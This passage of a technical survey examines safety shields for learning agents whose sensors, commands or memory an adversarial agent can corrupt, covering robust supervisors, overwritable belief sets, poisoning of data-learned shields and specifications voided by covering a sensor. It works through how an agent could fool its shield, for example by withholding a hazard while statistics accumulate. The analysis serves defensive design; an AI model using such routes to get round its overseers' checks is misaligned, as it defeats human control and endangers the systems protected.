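An agent on the same network as the shield may be able to both forge readings and override commands. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier defences that add a detector to the supervisor and disable all controllable events once they detect an attack. Such a defence fails if the damage occurs before the attack is detected. It also requires a plant that is safe to stop.

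Zheng and colleagues instead look for a supervisor that stays safe without detecting attacks. In their model, the attacker can replace the report of a vulnerable transition with any string from a set chosen for that transition. Deletion, replacement and insertion are special cases. They require the set of all strings that could occur under some combination of forged reports and altered commands to equal $K$.

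Zheng and colleagues prove that such a supervisor exists exactly when $K$ satisfies the controllability condition above and a new observability condition. The new condition requires that, for each permitted string and each event permitted after it, at least one possible report lets the supervisor enable the event without risk. Wakaiki and colleagues require the event to be available whatever report the attacker sends. Zheng and colleagues' supervisor therefore guarantees that the plant never leaves $K$, but the attacker may be able to prevent some permitted behaviour. If $K$ fails either condition, the engineer can look for a smaller specification that satisfies both.

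The supervisor keeps a belief set, which contains every state the plant may be in. It disables every controllable event that could lead to an unsafe state from at least one of them. It can update the set during the run in polynomial time per report, or engineers can compute all the sets in advance in exponential time.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a plant repeats the sequence $\alpha$, $\lambda$, $\mu$. A second $\alpha$ straight after the first would violate the specification. The attacker can hide $\lambda$ or add a false $\mu$ after it, and can report $\mu$ as another event, $\beta$. The supervisor remains safe by disabling $\alpha$ whenever the plant may have just performed it. But if the attacker can also force $\alpha$, no safe supervisor exists, however good its readings are.

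Meira-Góes, Marchand and Lafortune reach a similar goal in *Dealing with sensor and actuator deception attacks in supervisory control* (2022), where the attacker edits both readings and commands. They reduce the search for a robust supervisor to a standard supervisory control problem, which existing algorithms can solve. Putting the sensor and actuator into the enlarged game is much the same, since both methods make the attack part of the plant.

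### What an algorithm can decide

The arena of Meira-Góes and colleagues can be used to determine whether a robust supervisor exists when the set of compromised events is known and the attacker is all-out. The question is harder when the attacker wants to remain undetected. The supervisor then only has to be safe against attacks that stay undetected until they cause damage, but there may be infinitely many such attacks and infinitely many supervisors to test against them.

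Su (2020), in *On Decidability of Existence of Nonblocking Supervisors Resilient to Smart Sensor Attacks*, proves that it is decidable whether a nonblocking supervisor resilient to sensor attacks exists. An algorithm can always find such a supervisor or correctly report that there is none. *Nonblocking* means that the plant can always go on to complete its task. The proof covers attacks that a finite-state machine can describe and assumes a known limit on how many false events the attacker can substitute for one real event. Su leaves open how long the computation takes.

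Su illustrates resilience with a self-driving car whose position signal someone can forge. The shortest route to the owner's office is a right turn and two left turns. If the car starts these turns one junction too early, it ends up somewhere else, so forged positions could misdirect it without any reading looking wrong. The car is safe if it takes another route to the office, a left turn and then a right turn, because no forgery can make those turns lead to the wrong place without being noticed.

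Su's definition allows a supervisor to rely on detecting an attack before the damage occurs. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over. Detection alone helps little with the five-level tank, because a shield that detects false readings still has to choose a valve position.

Tai, Lin and Su (2023), in *On Decidability of Existence of Fortified Supervisors Against Covert Actuator Attackers*, obtain a comparable result for overridden commands. They start with a supervisor that an undetected attacker could defeat and ask whether another supervisor can produce the same normal behaviour and resist every such attacker. Two supervisors can produce the same behaviour with different commands, because enabling an event that the plant can't perform at that moment has no effect. The choice of commands can matter because the attacker reads them and may learn the plant's state from them.

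Tai and colleagues build one finite structure that represents all of the infinitely many supervisors with the same normal behaviour. They compute which damaging runs an undetected attacker could cause against at least one of these supervisors, remove the commands that make those runs possible, and prune whatever no longer works as a supervisor. If nothing is left, no resilient supervisor with that behaviour exists. They also discuss how to extend the result to attackers who don't care about detection.

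Lin and colleagues take a more practical but incomplete approach. They limit the supervisor to $n$ states and the attacker to $m$ states, then use an automatic solver to check a logical formula that states that some supervisor is safe against every such attacker. If no such supervisor exists, they raise $n$ and try again. A supervisor found this way is safe against attackers with up to $m$ states, but a larger attacker may still defeat it. Ruling that out requires a separate procedure that can find any successful attacker or prove that there is none. The limit on the attacker's size is a serious problem for shields, because nobody can put a small bound on the number of states of a neural network.

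### Sensors the attacker does not know about

All the defences so far assume that the attacker may know the plant, the supervisor and every sensor. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) studies what a defender gains from keeping one sensor secret. In the game, the defender chooses which sensors to query at each step and the attacker jams some of them. The attacker sees the true state and all the defender's actions, but at first doesn't know that the hidden sensor exists. The defender's first query to that sensor reveals it, and after a finite delay, whose length the defender knows, the attacker can jam it too.

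Since the two sides hold different views of the game, Udupa and colleagues model it as a *hypergame*, which contains the game as each player perceives it. They solve it backwards, first finding the situations from which the defender can reveal the sensor and then win, using the steps before the attacker can react. These situations become the defender's goal for the earlier stage, when the sensor is still secret. The solution shows when the defender should reveal the sensor, if doing so helps. They also prove that departing from the play the attacker expects gains the defender nothing if it doesn't reveal the sensor.

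The defender in this game aims to reach a goal state with probability 1, and a few good readings at the right moment can be enough for that. A shield, however, has to keep the system safe indefinitely. If an attacker can eventually jam every sensor of the tank without limit, a hidden sensor delays the first unsafe command by as many steps as it keeps working, but the shield eventually fails. A hidden sensor would help with a job of limited length, such as controlling the tank until an operator arrives to shut off the inflow.

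Relying on secrecy is also risky when the attacker is a learning agent, because the agent may discover the sensor from the shield's behavior or from documents that describe the installation. The protected float switch works even if the agent knows all about it.

### The attacker in the channel and the agent behind the shield

The supervisory control models place the attacker in the communication channel, where it can edit readings or commands from the first step. The supervisor can disable events in the plant but not these edits, so all of the attacker's influence is unfiltered in the enlarged game. A shielded agent may also have unfiltered influence, but some of its actions that affect the sensor can pass through the shield, which can block them.

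A supervisor that is robust against the channel attacker also works against an agent with the same powers or fewer. This holds even though the agent also chooses the valve commands, because the proofs already allow the plant to perform any enabled event at any time. The converse is false. The five-level tank has no safe shield against an attacker who can forge every reading from the start, but when the agent could forge readings only after a "calibrate" command, the enlarged game had a safe shield at all three levels, which refused the command.

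The model of Zheng and colleagues can express part of this difference. The set of possible false reports can vary between transitions, so an engineer can include the sensor's condition in the plant's state and allow only true reports while the sensor is accurate. "Calibrate" is then an ordinary controllable event that leads to states where readings can be forged, and the supervisor can disable it. Overrides need more work because the set of events the attacker can force is fixed for the whole run. The engineer would have to give "open" a different name in the states where the agent controls the actuator.

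Combining the two approaches can also make a shield less strict. If the tank with the "calibrate" command also has the float switch, the shield can now allow a calibration at level 2. The agent can forge the main sensor from then on, but the switch alone can keep the tank safe. The shield may never be able to allow a second calibration, because it can determine that the level is exactly 2 only after the switch has shown "below 2", and the water may never fall that far.

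## Memory the agent can overwrite

A shield whose sensor readings may be false has to rely more on its memory. Belief sets and robust supervisors combine the latest reading with a record of earlier commands and readings. An agent that can write to that record can mislead the shield even if every reading is correct.

### What a shield stores

The shield for the 100-litre tank stores how long the valve has held its setting. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) uses a version of this tank with whole-litre levels and at least three time steps between valve changes, so its shield also needs a timer. A shield with delayed readings stores a queue of recent commands, and one with missing readings stores a belief set.

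A shield never needs to store more than the belief set, a known result cited in *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015). Storing it can still take a lot of memory. *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) constructs a game of size proportional to $n$ in which a player with partial information needs on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits to win.

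The belief set that protects the five-level tank against a covered sensor is also a new target for the agent. After an exact reading of 2, an "open" action and a covered sensor, the stored set is {2, 3} and the shield should close the valve. If the agent changes the stored set to {1, 2}, the shield allows only "open", and the tank can overflow if its true level is 3. The shield can't detect the change because there is no reading to contradict the altered set, as the true reading of 3 did in the earlier example of overwritten memory.

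### Overwriting the memory before every decision

Suppose the agent can set the shield's entire memory to any value before every decision, but can't alter the shield's program or its current reading. A safe shield then exists exactly when some safe strategy depends only on the current reading. This result and the examples that follow don't come from a published source, but the proof is short.

If the agent can overwrite the shield's memory in any way, a safe shield exists exactly when there is a safe strategy that depends only on the shield's current reading $o$. If there is such a strategy, a shield can follow it and ignore the memory. Conversely, suppose some shield is safe against every way of overwriting its memory, and let $\lambda(m, o)$ be the set of actions it allows when its memory contains $m$ and its current reading is $o$. An agent could write the same value $m^*$ before every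 decision, so that the shield always allows $\lambda(m^*, o)$. Since the shield is safe against this agent too, $\lambda(m^*, \cdot)$ is a safe strategy that depends only on the reading.

The same idea shows that memory can't even make the shield more permissive. Take the memoryless shield that allows

$$\Lambda(o) = \bigcup_{m} \lambda(m, o),$$

which is every action that the original shield would allow with some memory value. In any run under $\Lambda$, each action is one that the original shield would have allowed if the agent had written the right value just beforehand. The original shield could therefore have produced the same run under attack, so the run is safe. An engineer who replaces the original shield with $\Lambda$ loses nothing.

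If the agent can overwrite only part of the memory, fixing the overwritable part at one value gives a shield that uses only the reading and the protected part. One protected bit is enough in the example of the spring-loaded sensor cover, which never blanks two readings in a row. A memoryless shield fails there because it has to respond to every missing reading in the same way. If it opens the valve, the environment player can bring the water to level 3 and then withhold a reading. If it closes the valve, the same attack works at level 1. The protected bit records whether the last exact reading and command left the level at "1 or 2" or at "2 or 3". When a reading is missing, the shield opens the valve in the first case and closes it in the second.

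### What a shield gives up without memory

The protected float switch from the previous section passes the test. Its shield closes the valve when the switch shows "at least 2" and opens it otherwise, so overwriting its memory achieves nothing. But this shield is stricter than one with sound memory:

| Known before | Command | Switch then shows | Possible levels | Allowed with sound memory | Allowed without memory |
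|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | at least 2 | 2 | open, close | close |
| 2 | close | at least 2 | 2 | open, close | close |
| 2 | open | at least 2 | 2, 3 | close | close |
| 2 or 3 | close | at least 2 | 2, 3 | close | close |

In the first two rows, letting the agent choose is safe only if the memory is sound. When the level may be 2 or 3, an agent that changes the entry to "2" can get permission to open the valve even if the level is actually 3.

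A memoryless shield has to be much more restrictive for the traffic light of Bloem and colleagues, because the light must show a red step between greens for different roads. If the shield shows green for the highway on some inputs and for the farm road on others, it can receive those inputs in consecutive steps and would then switch green directly from one road to the other. To be safe, it has to keep one of the roads red forever.

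The 100-litre tank has no safe memoryless shield. In the version by Waga and colleagues, an open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres per step, and a closed one lowers it by 0 or 1. A shield that sees only the level must open the valve at 1 litre and close it at 99. The environment can raise the level by one whenever the valve is open and lower it by one whenever it is closed. The water soon reaches a level where the command changes, and the next step takes it back across that level. The valve then switches again after one step, but the rule requires it to stay in each position for at least three.

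Engineers can sometimes recover the lost information from the plant. The traffic-light shield could read the lamps' current colours, and the tank's valve could have its own timer. These readings would have to be as trustworthy as the float switch's, since otherwise the agent could forge them instead of overwriting the memory.

### Searching for a memoryless strategy

Raju and colleagues prove that deciding whether a player with partial information has a memoryless winning strategy is NP-complete, including for safety games. An algorithm can check a proposed strategy in polynomial time by deleting every command the strategy doesn't use and searching for a path to an unsafe state. Finding a strategy may take much longer, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of readings.

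Raju and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by turning a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. The player assigns true or false to every variable once per clause, without seeing which clause is being checked. A memoryless player gives the same answers every time, so it wins only if a single assignment satisfies all the clauses. A player with memory could count the clauses and tailor its answers to each.

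Their paper is motivated by a different case, in which the forgetful player is the environment, such as a person sharing a workspace with a robot, whose behaviour may be arbitrary but not arbitrarily complex. A shield with overwritable memory is restricted in the same way. The problem is also NP-complete for a player with at most $k$ memory values, if $k$ is given in unary, so the result covers shields with a small protected memory. Ruling out memory makes the worst case easier than the Exptime-complete problem that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, but fewer plants have a safe shield.

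Raju and colleagues also show that, unlike in an ordinary safety game, there may be no winning strategy for either player when one player's memory is limited. An engineer who finds no safe memoryless shield may therefore also find no single attack that defeats every candidate.

Adding probabilities doesn't make the search easier. In *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024) prove that for a single player trying to reach a target, deciding whether a memoryless strategy succeeds with probability above a given threshold is NP-hard, even if only the first move is random. They also give a polynomial-space algorithm for two-player games in which both players have bounded memory. The bound on the opponent's memory is hard to justify if the opponent is a large neural network.

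### A safe action for every stored history

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a different risk, that a shield with memory runs out of safe actions. Their *proper shield* must have an answer for every observation $o$ and every shield state $h$. If $\varphi(a, o, h)$ means that action $a$ meets the requirements, they check before deployment that

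$$\forall o\; \forall h\; \exists a:\ \varphi(a, o, h).$$

The check treats both $o$ and $h$ as uncontrollable, as if an opponent chose them. This doesn't protect against overwritten memory, because the formula evaluates the action against the stored history. If $h$ is false, the shield may choose an action that is safe for the stored history but not for the real one. In the five-level tank with a missing reading, "open" is right for a stored {1, 2} and "close" is right for {2, 3}, so the shield always has an action to choose. If the agent swaps the two sets in memory, the shield chooses the wrong action.

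Protection against a forged history requires the last two quantifiers in the opposite order:

$$\forall o\; \exists a\; \forall h:\ \varphi(a, o, h).$$

For each observation, a memoryless shield needs a single action that is acceptable after every true history that fits the observation. This condition is sufficient if $\varphi$ also guarantees a safe position at the next step. The float switch meets the condition because "close" is acceptable after every history that ends with "at least 2".

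Kim and colleagues' main experiment happens to limit the harm a forged history could do. A robot with 23 distance sensors has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The collision rules use only the current sensor values and the robot's known movements. The memory is a queue of recent positions and actions, used to stop the robot from going in loops. Forging the queue could make the robot loop or keep it from making a useful move, but it wouldn't change the collision rules. Adding the queue raised the success rate of four trained agents by only two or three percentage points, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

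The check still matters for this robot because a badly designed queue can forbid every action. With a queue of 100 entries and a coarse grid for comparing actions, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same queue and a finer grid, it never ran out in the tests, but the check showed that it could. An agent that can write to the queue could cause this directly, even if it rarely happens in ordinary driving.

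Kim and colleagues say that their check may be overly cautious because it includes states that a shielded agent could never reach. But an agent that can overwrite the memory can reach every stored history, so including these states is not overly cautious.

### Monitors inside the program they check

Computer security has long had a version of this problem. An *inlined reference monitor* is a set of security checks that a tool inserts into a program's code, so the monitor runs inside the program it's supposed to restrict. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) point out in *Control-Flow Integrity* that such a program might jump around the checks. On Intel-compatible (x86) processors, it can even jump into the middle of an instruction. For example, the bytes 25 CD 80 00 00 encode a harmless arithmetic operation, but on Linux, starting execution at the second byte makes a system call.

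*Control-flow integrity* prevents these jumps by confining execution to a graph of permitted paths that engineers fix in advance. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, prove that it works on a simplified machine against an attacker who can rewrite all of the program's data at any moment. They split the memory into code $M_c$ and data $M_d$, and the 32 registers into three reserved ones, $R_{0-2}$, and the rest. With $pc$ as the address of the next instruction, an attack step is

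$$(M_c \mid M_d,\; R_{0-2} \mid R_{3-31},\; pc) \;\to_a\; (M_c \mid M_d',\; R_{0-2} \mid R_{3-31}',\; pc).$$

The attacker can change only the parts marked with a prime. Abadi and colleagues consider it necessary to protect the other parts, because an attacker who could change them could add new code and run it.

The danger lies in jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs, since the attacker can change the stored destination. Before each such jump, the inserted code

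1. copies the destination into a reserved register,
2. loads the label at that address into a second reserved register,
3. loads the expected label, which is written into the code itself, into a third, and
4. halts the program if the labels differ, and otherwise jumps to the copied address.

If an attacker changes the destination before the copy, the code checks the changed destination. After the copy, the attacker can't change the address the jump will use. The attacker can write a valid-looking label into data memory, but in the simpler of the paper's two methods, the machine does not execute data as code.

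This check is a memoryless strategy. Its decision depends only on the current destination and the fixed code, so it stores nothing from one jump to the next. It does need reserved registers to work in, but according to Abadi and colleagues, the proof requires these to be out of the attacker's reach only while the checking code runs.

A shield with a belief set wouldn't get the same protection from control-flow integrity. The technique would stop the program from skipping the shield's code, but that code could still run as written on a forged {1, 2} and output the wrong command. Abadi and colleagues say their method doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permitted control-flow graph. As an extension, they restrict each memory instruction to a range of addresses. A shield could use this to keep the program's other instructions from writing to its belief set. The restriction wouldn't stop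 an attacker who reaches the data by another route, as the attack step above allows.

*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) reports that the main compilers can add control-flow integrity checks with little overhead, and that Windows 10, Android and Chrome enforce some form of them. When the stack, which holds a program's function calls and local variables, is also protected, control-flow integrity can guarantee by induction that functions run in their proper order with uncorrupted arguments and variables. Like the memory premise in the shield's proof, this guarantee depends on storage that the attacker can't rewrite.

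### Recovering from a single overwrite

Sometimes the threat is a single fault instead of a persistent attacker. Edsger Dijkstra introduced *self-stabilization* in 1974 for this kind of problem. A self-stabilizing system reaches a legitimate state within finitely many steps from any starting state, however corrupted, and then stays in legitimate states unless another fault occurs.

Despite their similar name, the *k*-stabilizing shields of Bloem and colleagues are meant to keep corrections short, and they assume that the shield's memory is intact. To track what the design's intended behavior may have been, the shield stores a set of possible automaton states and a counter, which starts at $k$ after a violation and falls by one at each step. A second mistake while the counter is above 1 puts the shield into a permanent fail-safe state.

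Suppose the farm road has a green light and an attacker changes the traffic-light shield's memory to record a green light for the highway instead. If the design outputs green for the highway, the shield allows it, and the light changes without the required red step. Limiting the shield's later deviations from the design doesn't prevent this. An attacker could also write the fail-safe state into the memory. The shield would still enforce its safety rules as long as the rest of its memory was accurate, but it would permanently lose its limit on deviations.

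Some shields could recover from an overwrite. In the five-level tank with a sensor cover, the shield could replace its belief set with each exact reading it receives. After a single overwrite, its memory would then be correct again at the next exact reading. However, a shield that enters the "paradise" state described earlier stays there even if every later reading is accurate.

The memory may still recover too late to preserve a safety property. If the agent changes {2, 3} to {1, 2} while the reading is missing, the tank can overflow before the next reading arrives. A self-stabilizing shield therefore also needs a plant that can survive the wrong commands issued before the memory recovers. Self-stabilization does not help if the agent overwrites the memory before every decision, because the memory never has time to recover.

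Abadi and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from methods for tolerating random bit flips. Some of those methods also compare labels, but only after a jump has landed. This can catch an accidental jump to the wrong place, but an attacker can jump into the middle of a function, past the security check.

### Shields that learn from the agent's data

Some shields also store a model of the plant and update it while the agent explores. The agent's actions determine which data the shield collects, so the agent influences the shield's memory without writing to it.

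Waga and colleagues designed *dynamic shielding* for systems without a usable model. Their algorithm builds a finite-state model from the agent's past runs and regularly computes a new shield from it. It merges situations that have led to similar results, so the shield can block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them. The shield otherwise allows actions that don't appear in past runs, since blocking them would stop the agent from exploring. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced undesired events during training. This helps when an agent causes accidents out of ignorance, but the shield isn't guaranteed to prevent the first accident of a new kind. An agent that wanted to cause such an accident could avoid anything similar beforehand, so the shield would have no similar runs to learn from.

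Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the possible transitions are known and learn only their probabilities. They also assume that the environment doesn't change. The shield counts how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, written $D(s, a, s')$. In the simplest of their three methods, the estimated probability of reaching $s'$ is

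$$\hat T(s, a, s') = \frac{w + D(s, a, s') - 1}{\sum_{t} \big(w + D(s, a, t) - 1\big)},$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next states and $w$ sets the weight of the initial assumption that all of them are equally likely.

An agent could exploit this with the second inlet pipe from the earlier tank example. Suppose "open" at level 2 may leave the level at 2, raise it to 3 or, if the second pipe is connected, raise it to 4. The agent keeps the pipe disconnected while the shield collects its data. With $w = 2$, after 997 openings without a jump to 4, the estimated probability of an overflow is $1/1000$. The agent can then connect the pipe and cause the overflow at any time. The assumption that the environment doesn't change is false, even though the counts are accurate and nobody has tampered with the memory.

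Another of the methods gives an interval for each probability. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the permitted risk is 20%. A "robust" shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one uses the lower end and allows it. Using the upper end protects against errors from having too little data, but the intervals shrink as data accumulates, so if the agent keeps the pipe disconnected for long enough, the upper end also becomes small.

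An engineer can fix this case by recording in the state whether the pipe is connected. The shield then keeps separate counts for the connected and disconnected states, so the harmless openings no longer lower the estimated risk when the pipe is connected. As with the enlarged game, this works only for influences the engineer knows about.

The earlier result about $\Lambda$ suggests a more general limit. If an agent could make the stored data look any way it liked, the combined set of actions that the shield would allow under any possible dataset would have to be safe. A component learned from such data can safely remove actions that a fixed shield allows, as long as it always leaves at least one, but it can't safely add actions that the fixed shield blocks. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues are meant to start out cautious and allow more actions as the data improves, and an agent with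 this much influence could exploit that.

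## Specifications that can be met by breaking a sensor

So far the shield has had to keep the tank's level safe whatever happened to its sensor. Engineers often require safety only on the assumption that the sensor works, which seems reasonable because no shield can control a tank without any readings. In the five-level tank with the cover, the agent can blank the next reading by adding "cover" to a valve command. The specification for this tank could be that if no reading is ever missing, the level stays between 1 and 3.

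A shield can satisfy this specification and still let the tank overflow:

| Step | True level | Reading | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | open and cover |
| 1 | 3 | missing | open |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | |

The reading at step 1 is missing, so the condition after "if" is false for this run, and the overflow doesn't violate the specification. This run and the other tank results in this section don't come from a published source, but they are short enough to check by hand.

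In the original game, the same specification was harmless because no command affected whether a reading arrived. Once the sensor's condition is part of the game, the system player can make the assumption that readings arrive false. The solver then counts every position after a missing reading as won, much as it does after a failed abstraction. A solver that returns a single strategy might return one that never covers the sensor, but a shield that offers every winning action always offers covering the sensor. An agent that gains from an overflow can then take that action.

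### Requiring safety only while the assumption holds

The specification is the implication $A \to G$, where $A$ is the assumption and $G$ is the guarantee. Read literally, it applies to the whole run, so it doesn't matter whether $A$ or $G$ fails first. The shield could even satisfy it by letting the tank overflow while the sensor is working and covering the sensor afterwards.

A widely used method called GR(1) synthesis, short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", rules this out. It accepts only a restricted class of specifications, for which synthesis is much faster than for temporal logic in general. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, give the form as

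$$(\varphi_i^a \wedge \varphi_s^a \wedge \varphi_l^a) \to_s (\varphi_i^g \wedge \varphi_s^g \wedge \varphi_l^g),$$

where $a$ marks assumptions and $g$ guarantees. The subscripts $i$, $s$ and $l$ stand for initial conditions, safety properties and *liveness* properties, which require something to happen infinitely often. The arrow is a *strict implication*: the system may break a safety guarantee only after the environment has broken an assumption.

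Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show the difference between literal and strict implication with a system that grants requests. The environment must send infinitely many requests but may not repeat one before receiving a grant, and the system must grant each request in the next step. Under literal implication, the system can win by refusing every grant, because the environment must then either stop sending requests or repeat one too early, and both break its assumptions. Under strict implication, the system loses because it broke its guarantee first. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, refusing wins even under strict implication, since the system does not break that guarantee at any particular step.

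For the tank, strict implication prevents an overflow followed by a cover, but not a cover followed by an overflow. The shield allows these valve commands as long as no reading has been missing:

| Reading | Without "cover" | With "cover" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open, close |
| 2 | open, close | open, close |
| 3 | close | open, close |

The agent can therefore open the valve at level 3 if it covers the sensor in the same step. The overflow and the missing reading then occur together, so the guarantee doesn't fail before the assumption does. After the first missing reading, the shield allows every action.

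### Four goals and three scoring rules

Bloem and colleagues compare the problem to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. They name four goals for a synthesized system. It should be correct whenever the assumptions hold, and it should keep meeting its guarantees as well as possible when the assumptions fail. It should keep trying even where it can't force success, and it should help the environment meet the assumptions, or at least allow it to. The ordinary implication achieves only the first goal.

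They describe different approaches by scoring the possible outcomes. The numbers only show which outcomes are preferable, and for the tank they are as follows:

| Outcome | Implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missing reading, safe level | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Missing reading, safe level | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Missing reading, overflow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No missing reading, overflow | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

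The implication is satisfied even if the tank floods while its sensor is covered. The error-resilient scores rank a safe level higher, and a shield that can prevent the sensor from being covered can secure a score of 2 in every run by never allowing two missing readings in a row. Guaranteeing a 2 in every run amounts to dropping the assumption and requiring $G$ unconditionally. Bloem and colleagues expect this to be possible only rarely, because engineers usually add an assumption when they need it.

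The cooperative scores also discourage covering the sensor when the level stays safe. Bloem and colleagues describe two conditions from earlier work with a similar aim. An *assumption-preserving* system never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A *best-effort* system may prevent this only if no system that achieves the guarantee could have avoided it. Both conditions rule out covering the sensor here, since the shield can keep the level safe without doing so.

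### Assumptions the shield cannot falsify

Another remedy is to reject the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts from a specification that no system can satisfy and computes an assumption that makes it achievable. In one example, the output "out" must stay on until the input "in" arrives, which may never happen. Assuming that "in" eventually arrives makes the specification achievable. Assuming that "out" is eventually on also works formally, because the system can leave "out" off forever, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the implication from assumption to specification without doing anything useful. The paper therefore requires that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.

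*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) has a stricter condition, that an assumption be *ensurable*. This means that after every history from which the assumption can still hold, the environment has a strategy that makes it hold. In a variant of the tank example, the cover works only at level 3 and the tank starts at level 2. The environment player can keep the water at 2 forever, so some environment satisfies "no reading is ever missing", as the 2008 condition requires. But the water may also rise to 3, where the shield can allow the cover, and then its obligations no longer apply. The environment player can't prevent the cover at that level, so the assumption isn't ensurable.

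Brenguier proves that the ensurable assumptions are exactly those that don't restrict the system's outputs. An assumption restricts them if, after some history from which it can still hold, the system has a strategy that is certain to break it. The proof relies on one of the two players always having a winning strategy in these games, so if the environment can't enforce the assumption after some history, the system can force the assumption to fail.

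An assumption that concerns only the inputs is always ensurable, provided that at least one sequence of inputs satisfies it. "No reading is ever missing" is such an assumption if the environment player can choose readings freely, since readings are inputs to the shield. But the enlarged game adds the rule that a reading is missing after every "cover", which makes the input depend on the shield's output. GR(1) allows such a rule as a safety assumption. After a cover, the environment player then has no move that satisfies both assumptions.

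*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) calls a similar condition *implementability* and shows how badly a specification can fail without it. In the paper, a system strategy wins under an assumption if it achieves the guarantee against every environment strategy that always satisfies the assumption. If the system can falsify the assumption, there may be no such environment strategy, and then every system strategy wins. This applies to the tank when the shield can cover the sensor, so even a shield that never covers it and opens the valve at level 3 would win.

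Anand and colleagues also want assumptions to be *permissive*, which means excluding no run that achieves the guarantee. The assumption "No reading is ever missing" fails this test too, because the tank can stay safe when a reading is missing.

### Testing a specification for the loophole

Ehlers and Raman describe a simple check on GR(1) specifications. The engineer adds a guarantee that is impossible to meet and solves the game again. Under strict implication, the system can force an assumption to fail from any position that is still winning.

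In one application of the check, two robots share a workspace. The controlled robot could trap the other one in a row of cells, which broke the assumption that the other robot would eventually move out of the way. After the assumption was changed so that it also held when the other robot was in the top row, the system could still meet its specification, and the check found no more positions where the controlled robot could break the assumption.

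For the tank, the check flags all three safe levels if the shield can allow "cover". It flags none if the command doesn't exist or if the agent can cover the sensor without permission. In the latter case, the agent's influence on the sensor is unfiltered, so the game gives it to the environment player, who can choose never to use it. This makes the assumption ensurable, even though the agent can still break it at any time. Ensurability therefore shows only that the shield can't cause the assumption to fail.

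The same gap appears when an algorithm chooses the assumption. The method of Chatterjee and colleagues finds the positions from which the two players could achieve the guarantee together, then forbids every environment move that leaves this set. Computing this assumption takes polynomial time. On the tank, it forbids the water from rising from 3 to 4 or falling from 1 to 0. The environment player can satisfy it by leaving the level unchanged. Every valve command is safe under this assumption, but the water level in a real tank can still change in both of the forbidden ways.

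For guarantees that also include liveness, the method adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many opportunities to do so. Finding the smallest set of such conditions is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues do not require the smallest set, and compute sufficient, implementable and permissive assumptions in $O(n^4)$ time for a game with $n$ positions.

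The mathematics may also leave engineers several assumptions to choose from. Chatterjee and colleagues claim that, from a given starting position, there is a unique smallest safety assumption that doesn't restrict the system. Brenguier gives a counterexample in which the system picks one of two outputs and needs a matching input. It is enough to forbid the wrong input after one of the outputs, no matter which, because the system can pick that output. The 2008 algorithm still has a unique answer because it looks for an assumption that works from every position, which requires forbidding the wrong input after both outputs. More generally, Brenguier shows that a specification can have infinitely many weakest ensurable assumptions, none of which includes another.

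### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) keeps the assumption but restricts the system's strategies. In its main example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a small maze. The robot has to visit two corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the obstacle visits the other two infinitely often. The standard tool, slugs, produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to leave its first corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can't return, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

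They require the strategy to be *non-conflicting*. If $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the set of infinite runs possible under a strategy $f$, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ the set of runs that satisfy the assumption, the condition is

$$\mathrm{pfx}(\mathcal{L}(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}(\mathcal{L}(f) \cap \mathcal{L}_A),$$

where $\mathrm{pfx}$ gives all finite beginnings of the runs in a set. However a run under $f$ begins, the environment must still be able to continue it in a way that satisfies the assumption. This can't be an extra clause in the specification, because a single run doesn't show what else the environment could have done.

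In the simplest case, the assumption is that the run visits a set $F_A$ infinitely often, and the guarantee is that it visits a set $F_G$ infinitely often. Let $Q$ be the set of all positions and $\mathrm{Pre}^1(P)$ the positions from which the system can force the next position to be in $P$. The usual algorithm computes

$$\nu Z.\,\mu Y.\,\nu X.\;\; (F_G \cap \mathrm{Pre}^1(Z)) \,\cup\, \mathrm{Pre}^1(Y) \,\cup\, ((Q \setminus F_A) \cap \mathrm{Pre}^1(X)).$$

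The symbol $\mu$ means the algorithm starts with the empty set and adds positions until nothing changes, and $\nu$ means it starts with all positions and removes positions until nothing changes. A position can be winning in three cases: it is in $F_G$ and the system can stay in the winning region, the system can force progress from it, or it is outside $F_A$ and the system can wait there for the environment to fulfil its assumption. The third case causes the problem because it includes positions from which the system can keep the run out of $F_A$ forever.

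Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth set, $W$, and replace the last term with

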